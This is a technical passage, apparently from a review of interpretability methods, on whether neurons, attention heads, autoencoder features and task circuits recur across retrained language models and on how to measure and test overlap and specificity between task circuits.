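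Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four copies of a 3-million-parameter model without matching individual heads across them. They estimated how much each of the model's 16 heads promotes or suppresses particular next tokens, then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar profiles close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers and word endings, appeared in similar parts of the map in all four copies, which suggests that the heads divide up text in a similar way each time. But the comparison relies on looking at plots, and a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the main copy, so a similar overall shape is not very surprising.

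### Different solutions to the same arithmetic

Two copies might use the same method even if they contain different units. Researchers tested this on networks small enough for the whole calculation to be worked out, often using modular addition, which is addition on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2).

A network can solve this by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. Using 150° per hour works just as well. Then 9 becomes 1,350°, which is the same as 270°, and 5 becomes 750°, which is the same as 30°. The total is 300°, which is the angle for 2 at 150° per hour. Two networks that learned different angles would use the same method, but a neuron that tracked an angle in one might have no counterpart in the other.

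Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found this kind of variation in networks that learned group composition, which generalises modular addition to other operations, such as combining rotations and reflections of a shape. The networks all used one general method but differed in which components they learned and in what order. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference in networks that learned modular addition, where changing the architecture or the initial weights could lead a network to a qualitatively different algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues, in their review of this research, describe the evidence from toy models as mixed.

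These networks learned a single task and no language, so we can't use them to estimate how often language models differ in the same way. They do show that networks can reach the same correct answers with different algorithms, or implement the same algorithm in different units.

### Features from retrained autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has its own training seed, so the features it learns can change even when the language model stays the same. Many researchers hoped that these features would recur more reliably than neurons, because each feature ideally has one meaning.

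Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activation. Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one using each kind of vector separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

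The choice of matching rule made almost no difference here. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best match among 33,000 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Chance matches are a much bigger problem when comparing attention patterns, which always have something in common.

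Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses some of the model's meaningful features, and a researcher can't conclude that the model lacks a concept just because no feature in the autoencoder represents it.

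How much two autoencoders agree also depends on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger autoencoders and more with longer training. Autoencoders that limit activity with a penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with such a penalty had reported over 90% agreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9 and reports that about 20% of features matched between seeds after training on 200 million activations. Similar autoencoders trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288 activations had almost no features in common. A low match rate may therefore mean only that the autoencoders needed more training, but this probably doesn't fully explain Paulo and Belrose's result, since they trained on 8 billion tokens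 and used a looser threshold.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 autoencoders and found that unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every autoencoder. For example, one autoencoder might have two features that point north and east, and another might have two that point north-east and south-east. No feature in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a feature in the other, yet both pairs can describe any point on the same flat map. For unstable features, it is therefore safer to report the subspace than a list of feature numbers.

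### Models from different families

Models from different developers differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer as well as seed. *FNF* compares such models by using independent component analysis to extract 64 groups of neurons from each. It averages the activity of each group at every token, then calculates the rank correlation between each group in one model and each group in the other, and reports the highest of the 4,096 results.

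Models with a common origin usually scored high. Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 against its chat version. The chat version scored 0.83 against Llemma, a mathematics model made by training a Llama 2 model on 700 billion more tokens. Models trained separately scored much lower. Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture as Llama 2 but were trained on different data, scored 0.30 and 0.21 against it. Other pairs of unrelated models scored from 0.17 to 0.38.

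Since the method keeps the best of 4,096 pairs, these low scores are quite strong evidence that the groups it finds don't carry over between independently trained models. But it extracted them from only ten passages of text, and another method might find groups that match better. None of the comparisons changed only the seed, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the training data. Data may matter a lot, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 against the 3B model in the same series and 0.46 against the 1.5B model, well above the scores for unrelated families.

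A more practical test is whether an intervention developed on a few models works on others. Researchers had found they could compress a task into a single vector. Suppose a prompt gives five words with their opposites, then a new word. The model's internal state at some layer then contains information about which task to do. Researchers save that state as a task vector and substitute it into the same layer while the model processes a word with no examples. If the method works, the model still answers with the opposite. A function vector serves the same purpose but combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the model's state instead of replacing the state.

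Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
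|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The results in all three rows are optimistic because they use whichever layer worked best for each combination. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures, such as the number of layers or heads, but found no clear pattern.

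The large gain from better settings shows that some of the failures came from applying one model's settings to another. In the original research on GPT-J, ten heads were enough to make a good function vector. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for naming capital cities did nothing until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model. If the vector needs this many heads, it isn't accurate to say that only a few heads in Mistral 7B are responsible for the task, even though the intervention works with enough of them. When a vector fails altogether, the model may still represent the task, but in a form that a change to one layer can't reproduce.

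Da Silva and colleagues found a similar problem with DoLa, a method for making answers more factual. DoLa compares a model's predictions at its final layer with those at an earlier one, on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually. It clearly improved the original Llama model's scores on a truthfulness test but did little for most of the other models tested. In several of those, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so the earlier layer gave no useful contrast.

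### Which descriptions carry over

The more specifically a description picks out individual parts of a model, the less likely it is to hold in a retrained copy. Retrained copies reliably develop previous-token heads at a similar point in training and at roughly similar depths, though the exact layer varies. Most individual neurons and many middle-layer heads have no close counterpart. Retrained networks can even use different algorithms, though the evidence for this comes mainly from toy networks. Across model families, a broad finding such as "the model forms an internal representation of the task" holds more often than a claim about how many heads are involved or which layer to change.

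Most comparisons between retrained language models measure how units behave on general text rather than repeating a circuit search for a particular task, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters. It is therefore still largely unknown how far a circuit for a task such as indirect object identification would recur in retrained copies of a much larger model.

A researcher who wants to test this on a small model can use the PolyPythias copies. After checking that every copy can do the task, the researcher should run the search from scratch in each one, with the same prompts and settings. It helps to define each role in advance by what a head attends to and how removing it changes the answer, and then to count how many copies contain a head that fits. Repeating the search with resampled prompts within each copy measures how much the results vary when the model stays the same.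 Disagreement between copies is evidence that they differ only if it exceeds that variation.

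## Measuring the overlap between two tasks

When a search returns many of the same units for two tasks, the model may be using one mechanism for both. But a Jaccard index of 0.4 between the two sets can be strong evidence of this or no evidence at all, depending on how large the sets are, how many units the search returns regardless of the task, and how well two searches for the same task agree.

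### How each measure can mislead

Circuits for different tasks often differ in size, which limits how high their Jaccard index can be. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares circuits for ten tasks, using the smallest circuit for each task that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, subject–verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's edges, while a task about the colours of objects needed 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes can't have a Jaccard index above 0.24 (0.71 / 3.00), even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller.

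To avoid this limit, some researchers divide the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set, a measure called intersection over minimum (IoM). Others report directed containment, the share of one set's units that the other set also contains. Each pair of sets has two containment values, one for each set, and the higher value is the IoM.

Here are three pairs of sets from a model with 1,000 units. In each pair, half of the smaller set is also in the other set.

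| Size of A | Size of B | Shared units | Jaccard | Share of A in B | Share of B in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 400 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The IoM is 0.50 in every row, but the overlap in the last row is much closer to chance than the others. A random set of 400 units would contain about 40 of A's 100 units, only slightly fewer than the observed 50. In the second row, a random set of 100 units would contain about 2 of B's 20, and A contains 10. A high IoM may therefore just mean that one set is very large. In the ten-task comparison, directed containment depended mainly on circuit size. When two sets are the same size, the IoM is 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so reporting both adds no information.

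The measured overlap also depends on the definition of a unit. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which examines how models compute and check arithmetic, counts an edge separately at each token position. Otherwise, an edge that one task uses at the first number and another uses at the equals sign would count as shared.

All these measures need a cut-off, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers have no well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit. As the cut-off loosens, both sets grow towards the whole model and every measure eventually reaches 1. Trying several cut-offs is therefore worthwhile. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared language and arithmetic tasks using the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness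 above 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, the broad separation between the two kinds of task held under all three. Some details changed, probably because the top 2.5% included more edges than an easy task requires, such as writing "2 * 1 + 3" in words.

Rank correlation needs no cut-off, because it compares the order of all the units' scores. But most units hardly matter for either task, and their order largely determines the result. Suppose two tasks have the same 100 most important units, in the same order, and the other 900 are in random order. The Jaccard index for the top 100 is 1, but the rank correlation is only about 0.27. If instead the units ranked 1–100 for one task are ranked 101–200 for the other and vice versa, while the remaining 800 keep the same order, the rank correlation is 0.99, although the two top-100 sets have no units in common.

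Another option is to weight each unit by its score, so that sharing an important unit counts for more:

weighted overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the absolute scores of unit i on the two tasks, scaled so that each task's scores add up to 1. Suppose each task has ten units, and the only one they share scores 0.55 on both, while the other nine score 0.05 each. The Jaccard index is 1/19, or 0.05, but the weighted overlap is 0.55 / 1.45, or 0.38. Kisako and colleagues suspect that real circuits sometimes follow this pattern. In their experiments, some circuits with little overlap could still partly perform each other's tasks, and they suggest that a few shared edges account for much of the performance.

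Weighting only helps if the sizes of the scores are accurate. In pilot experiments for *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, two score-based measures gave very similar results for every pair of circuits, probably because EAP and EAP-IG estimate the order of edges better than the size of their effects. A single unit with a huge score on every task would also make all pairs look alike. For now, it is most useful to report the Jaccard index and the size of each set, since readers can calculate the number of shared units, the IoM and the chance level from these.

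### The overlap expected by chance

If two random sets each contain a fraction p of a model's units, a given unit is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The IoU expected by chance is 0.005 when each set contains 1% of the units, 0.053 at 10% and 0.18 at 30%. For sets that contain different fractions p and q, it is about pq / (p + q − pq). The IoM expected by chance is the fraction of the model's units in the larger set.

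Researchers should compare each overlap measure with its own chance level. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that circuits containing 5% of a model's parameters shared 13–18% of those parameters with each other, and correctly compares this with the 5% expected by chance. The chance level for the Jaccard index would be 2.6%, and using it here would make the overlap look about twice as large relative to chance.

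The number of units that two random sets share follows a hypergeometric distribution. For two sets of 100 drawn from 1,000 units, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.8. An overlap of 20 units would be very unlikely by chance, but the Jaccard index would be only 0.11. Large models have so many edges that even a small overlap will usually be statistically significant. In the ten-task comparison, nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, but the median Jaccard index was 0.11.

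These calculations assume that every unit is equally likely to be in a set, which is rarely true of a real search. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits in two Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% in one and 98.5% in the other). Each model has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. Two random sets of 20 components would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05. If both sets were instead drawn at random from the 26 MLP blocks, the expected index would be about 0.63 and the lowest possible index would be 0.54. A better comparison therefore uses random sets with the same number of units of each type as the real sets, and preferably the same number in each layer.

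### When every task shares a core

Even a well-matched random set doesn't account for units that the search returns for every task. Suppose a model has 1,000 units and each task's pattern contains 100 of them, with the same 60 in every pattern and the other 40 chosen at random from the remaining 940. Two tasks will share the 60, plus about 40 × 40 / 940 = 1.7 others by chance.

Jaccard index = 61.7 / (200 − 61.7) ≈ 0.45

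This is more than eight times the chance level of 0.053, but the two tasks have in common only what all the tasks share. Without the 60 core units, each pattern has 40 units and the index is 1.7 / (80 − 1.7), or about 0.02.

Overlap specific to a pair of tasks is still measurable after the core is removed. If the two tasks also shared 20 of the 40 remaining units, the index would be about 0.67 with the core and 0.34 without it.

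| What two patterns of 100 units have in common | Jaccard | Jaccard without the core |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.05 | – |
| A core of 60 units | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| A core of 60 units and 20 others | 0.67 | 0.34 |

To identify the core, researchers need patterns for several varied tasks. With only two tasks, the units they share are the only candidates for a core, so removing them would always reduce the overlap to zero. If all the tasks involved arithmetic, the "core" could include units specific to arithmetic.

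Exactly what researchers remove also matters. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* reports that excluding a network shared by all tasks cut every circuit to half its size or less, but lowered the median Jaccard index only from 0.11 to 0.10. The excluded edges can't all have been in every circuit. If they had been, any two circuits would have shared at least half the edges of the larger one, and their index before the exclusion would have been at least 1/3. The exclusion probably also covered edges that only some circuits contained, so the small drop doesn't show how much the edges common to every circuit contributed to the overlap.

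Another way to allow for a core of shared neurons is to compare the overlap between tasks in the same domain with the overlap between tasks in different domains. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The average Jaccard index was 0.129 for tasks in the same domain and 0.030 for tasks in different domains. The chance level is 0.0005, so even tasks in different domains overlapped about 60 times more than random sets would. Comparing the two averages is much more informative than comparing either with chance, because a core common to all 46 tasks would raise both. The difference between them was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), and the pattern held at cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%.

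### The ceiling for a single task

Repeated searches for one task rarely agree perfectly, so even a task compared with itself will usually score below 1. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 units are responsible for a task, and each search finds a random 80 of them plus 20 irrelevant units. Two searches will share about 64 relevant units, for a Jaccard index of about 0.47. If another task used the same 100 units, its overlap with the first would also be about 0.47. A reader who expected identical mechanisms to score 1 would wrongly conclude that the tasks were quite different.

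The right ceiling is therefore the overlap between two searches for the same task on fresh prompts. Both searches must use the same method, settings and number of prompts as the comparison between tasks. Li and Subramani found that component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A ceiling that mixed the two methods would be lower than the overlap between tasks that it was supposed to limit.

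With a lower reference point and a ceiling, a researcher can place an observed overlap between them:

position = (observed − lower reference) / (ceiling − lower reference)

Suppose two tasks have an index of 0.47 and the ceiling is 0.80. Measured from the chance level of 0.05, the overlap is 56% of the way to the ceiling. But if the tasks have a common core that would produce an index of 0.45 on its own, the overlap should be measured from 0.45, and it is only 6% of the way. These percentages are a guide to the size of an overlap and don't measure how much of a mechanism the two tasks share. If the ceiling is close to the lower reference, the search is too unstable to compare tasks.

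Both the overlap and the ceiling are estimates, so they need confidence intervals. One way to get them is as follows:

1. Draw two separate sets of prompts for each task, all the same size. Call them A1 and A2 for the first task and B1 and B2 for the second. Run the same search on all four.
2. Average the Jaccard indices for A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. This is the ceiling.
3. Average the indices for the four pairs that combine an A with a B. This is the overlap between tasks.
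4. Subtract the overlap from the ceiling. Repeat the whole procedure with new prompts at least 100 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the average difference were 0.08 and the range were 0.03 to 0.13, the two tasks' patterns would differ by more than sampling noise can explain. A range that included zero wouldn't prove the patterns were the same, especially if it were wide. When new prompts aren't available, researchers can split the existing ones into random halves, but the range will probably be too narrow because every split reuses the same prompts. They should split the prompts before any resampling with replacement, because otherwise copies of one prompt can end up in both halves and raise the ceiling.

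These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A claim about kinds of task, such as "arithmetic tasks overlap more than language tasks", also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, but each task appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't 45 independent pieces of evidence. Shuffling the labels of whole tasks accounts for this.

The overlap between two very similar tasks can serve as a rough substitute for the ceiling when nobody has measured it. In the ten-task comparison, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had a Jaccard index of 0.43. The median of 0.11 looks less negligible compared with 0.43 than with 1. Three tasks that involve tracking people or objects averaged 0.27.

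### String operations in a small transformer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. They found a circuit for each operation by learning which neuron activations they could replace with averages while preserving the model's output. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Overlap was higher among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end, which had indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMs of around 0.60.

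Mondorf and colleagues don't report a chance level, but we can roughly estimate one from the circuits' sizes. The smallest circuit, for copying a string, kept 13% of the activations, and the largest, for putting the second of two strings before the first, kept 39%. Two random sets would have an index of 0.07 if both were the size of the smallest circuit and 0.24 if both were the size of the largest, so the chance level for every pair is within that range. The overlaps between reversing, swapping and shifting are clearly higher, but an index of 0.20 to 0.30 could be close to chance for two large circuits.

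The true chance levels are probably higher still, because circuits tend to use the same parts of the model. Circuits for operations on a single string kept few activations in most of the decoder, the half of the model that generates the output, but more in the modules that bring in information from the input. Suppose two circuits each keep a random 40% of the activations in the same half of a model and none in the other. Each has 20% of all activations, so the formula gives a chance level of 0.11. But the true chance level is 0.4 / 1.6, or 0.25, because both circuits are confined to the same half. Much of the overlap between most pairs could therefore come from circuits being concentrated in the same modules.

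The study doesn't include a ceiling based on fresh data either. Mondorf and colleagues searched for one circuit five times with different random seeds and got the same result each time. But every search used the same examples, so this shows that the search is consistent, not that new examples would give the same circuit.

The three circuits that overlapped most were worse than others at performing each other's tasks. The swapping circuit reversed 27% of strings correctly, and none of the other five combinations of circuit and task exceeded 7%. By comparison, the circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time. An IoM of 0.60 leaves 40% of the smaller circuit unshared, and those units may be essential. The test was also hard because activations outside a circuit stayed at their averages for the circuit's own task, even when it was tested on another task. The poor performance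 is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from the overlap, but it doesn't prove that the mechanisms are different.

### Attention heads in Gemma-9B

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for the attention heads that Gemma-9B needs to distinguish correct examples from incorrect ones in three tasks: judging grammar, checking equations and checking the answers to word problems. They ran the search 20 times per task and compared the heads that passed three thresholds for how often the search selected them.

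At the 50% threshold, grammar and equations had a Jaccard index of about 0.20. At 75%, their index fell to about 0.09, while the index for equations and word problems was about 0.10. At 95%, all the tasks overlapped very little. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that grammar and equations share many weak heads, equations and word problems share stronger ones, and each task has its own "super-heads".

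The evidence for this is thin, because it includes neither a chance level nor a same-task ceiling. A stricter threshold leaves fewer heads, which lowers the chance level as well as the overlap. Two random sets would score 0.20 if each contained a third of the model's heads, and 0.09 if each contained a sixth. Without the sizes of the sets, we can't tell whether the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 is more than a fall in the chance level. The difference between 0.09 and 0.10 is also tiny. If each set had 20 heads, sharing four instead of three would raise the index from 0.08 to 0.11.

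Unstable searches could explain the lack of overlap at 95%. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that the selected heads varied between trials, and suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits. If the 95% threshold means selection in at least 19 of 20 trials, a head with a 90% chance of selection in each trial would pass only 39% of the time. If all of a task's important heads were like this, two sets of 20 trials on that same task would have an overlap of only about 0.24. The researchers could check for this using the existing trials. For each task, they could compare the heads that pass a threshold in the first ten trials with those that pass it in the last ten, then see whether different tasks overlap any less than these two halves do.

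## Checking whether shared components serve every task

Two tasks may share a component only because every task needs it. For example, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a small set of neurons in three models with 70 billion parameters ruined their performance on every task tested. Masking these neurons one at a time had little effect. As the researchers masked more of them, the models kept working almost normally until their performance suddenly collapsed.

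Removing a common core of components from the overlap calculation shows how much of the overlap the core accounts for. Finding out what the model uses the core for requires an ablation experiment.

### The ablation test

The test is to ablate each task's pattern in turn and measure accuracy on all the tasks, not just the one the pattern came from. Random sets of the same size and type show how much damage to expect from removing that many units of that kind. Here are some made-up results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

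| Pattern ablated | Addition | Agreement | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| Agreement | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Translation | 54 | 47 | 50 |
| Random set | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Addition loses 60 points without its own pattern and only 5 without a random set, so the pattern matters for addition. But addition also loses 50 and 54 points without the other two patterns. Li and Subramani summarise this comparison as a specificity gap:

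specificity gap = drop on a task from ablating its own pattern − average drop on that task from ablating the other tasks' patterns

For addition, the gap is 60 − 52 = 8 points. A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own pattern than on those of other tasks.

The gap compares figures within a column, so it isn't affected by some tasks being more fragile than others. The whole table is worth reporting as well as the gaps, because the rows show how specific each pattern is to its task. Ablating the addition pattern lowers scores on the other tasks by only 10 and 15 points, so the pattern is fairly specific to addition, even though addition also depends on units in the other two patterns.

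The test fails if every ablation reduces accuracy to chance, because all the gaps will then be close to zero whatever the patterns contain.

### Why random controls need several draws

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives a clear example of a specific set of heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories and a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Four attention heads in the first layer looked likely to do the retrieval. The table shows the effect of setting different heads to zero. A lower loss means better predictions of ordinary text.

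| Heads set to zero | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four retrieval heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The two sets of four heads matter about equally for ordinary text, but only one set matters for retrieval. Removing the whole layer harms retrieval only slightly more than removing that set, but it severely degrades performance on everything else.

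A single random set of heads can also be a misleading control. In Pythia 1B, Xu ablated 11 heads that appeared to perform induction, and accuracy on an induction task with random tokens fell from 4.05% to zero. Ablating the same number of heads in each layer, chosen at random, raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight more random draws gave an average of 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The difference between ablating the circuit and ablating a control therefore ranges from less than 1 point to 36 points depending on the draw, although the intact model scores only 4%. Xu tried several explanations for the increase, and none held up.

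The same check in OLMo 1B, another small open model, gave results between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1.00%. Xu therefore considers one draw adequate when its effect is small, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But one draw can't show how much draws vary, so always using several is safer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four random sets, and Jamaa and colleagues used 15 per model.

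The number of random sets drawn also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a task's pattern were no different from a random set, it would have a 1 / (n + 1) chance of doing more damage than all n random sets. That chance is 1 in 2 with one random set and 1 in 20 with 19.

Controls should contain the same kinds of unit as the pattern, preferably in the same layers, as when measuring overlap. This matters most in small models, where ablating random components can do severe damage. Li and Subramani ablated a circuit for a multiple-choice task, found with a cut-off of 30%, in OLMo-2-1B, which has 272 components. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 28–30%, but ablating a random set of the same size also reduced it to 38–63%.

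A test that finds no specificity also needs a check, since it may be unable to detect any. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes such a check, using small models trained to follow both a copying rule and a memorised rule. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the seven models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP blocks for the memorised rule. The search distinguished the two mechanisms, because the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The circuits still had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 for random circuits of the same sizes. Even mechanisms known to be separate can therefore overlap more than chance would predict.

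### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani ran the fullest version of the test on components and neurons. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of the ARC school science questions. They studied two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

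They scored every unit on each example with EAP-IG, and separately with RelP, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's consensus circuit contains the units that appear in at least a share P of its examples' circuits. Reuse@P is the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers.

For example, suppose four prompts have the circuits {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 6, 7} and {1, 8, 9, 10}. At P = 50%, a unit must appear in at least two of them, so the consensus circuit is {1, 2, 3}. It contains 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the units in the respective circuits, so Reuse@50% is the average, about 56%. At P = 100%, only unit 1 remains and reuse falls to 25%.

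These are the main results at P = 50%. "Necessity" is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the consensus circuit than from ablating a random set, as a fraction of its original accuracy.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
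| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits contain mostly the same units from one example to the next, but ablating a task's own circuit does hardly more damage than ablating another task's. Ablating a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than others, though few of the neurons recur across examples. These results came from setting units to zero, and replacing them with averages gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

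The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the 10% cut-off. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per example, and many of them may have scores close to zero and rank that high by chance. But reuse was far lower for neurons than for components at every cut-off down to 1%, so the choice of cut-off probably isn't the whole explanation.

High reuse doesn't prove that a model has a settled mechanism either. Li and Subramani found that reuse in OLMo-2-1B was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model still did no better than chance on most of the tasks, and fell as training continued.

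Component circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For neurons, the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.16 on the same task, and most pairs of tasks had an overlap close to zero, except the two halves of ARC, at 0.35 to 0.56. Differences between an EAP-IG circuit in one paper and a RelP circuit in another are therefore likely to reflect the methods more than the tasks.

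### Whether components really lack specificity

The 0.7-point gap is less conclusive than it looks, because these circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain between 19 and 24 of them, judging by the reported sizes and compositions. Removing that many blocks will probably make the model fail at everything, whichever task the circuit came from.

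When a circuit contains most of a model's components of one type, too few remain outside it to build a matching random control set. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for the control. The necessity figures for components are therefore unreliable in such cases. Neuron circuits avoid this problem because they contain only about 1% of a model's neurons.

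The RelP results also suggest that the number of MLP blocks in a circuit affects its specificity. In the two Gemma models, RelP circuits contained at most about half of the blocks, and the specificity gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, most circuits contained well over half of the blocks, and the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models are too few to establish the cause, but component circuits can evidently be somewhat specific when they leave enough of the model intact.

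Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% made the component circuits smaller, but for most tasks they were still not specific. At a cut-off of 1%, which left only 3 to 12 components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components both tasks used and those only one used. For this experiment, they counted only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as the task that used them. Given the result for addition, claiming that component circuits are never task-specific would be too strong.

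### Indirect objects and learned features

Indirect object identification was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its consensus circuit didn't reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B using features learned by sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely.

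Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that those that pick out the name differ between examples. This is plausible, but the second ablation was also much larger. It removed the top 10%, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, and they don't report ablating a random set of that size for comparison. If they are right, a consensus circuit can leave out the features that do the task.

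On these six tasks, learned features behaved much like neurons:

| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Average reuse | Average specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% (range across tasks) | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| Learned features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The main advantage of features was smaller circuits, with an average of 226 features per consensus circuit compared with 2,242 neurons. Autoencoders with four times as many features didn't improve reuse. But the experiment covered only one model, and the ablations left the autoencoders' reconstruction errors in place. In one layer, those errors made up about half of the variation in activations, so the model may have kept information that the ablated features didn't capture.

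### Larger models

Li and Subramani tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a much larger experiment on six models with 24 to 123 billion. For each of its 46 tasks, the researchers replaced the activations of the task's top neurons with values from an alternative prompt and measured accuracy on the other 45. This gave 2,070 combinations. These are the average losses of accuracy:

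| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Overall | 25.9% | 2.5% |

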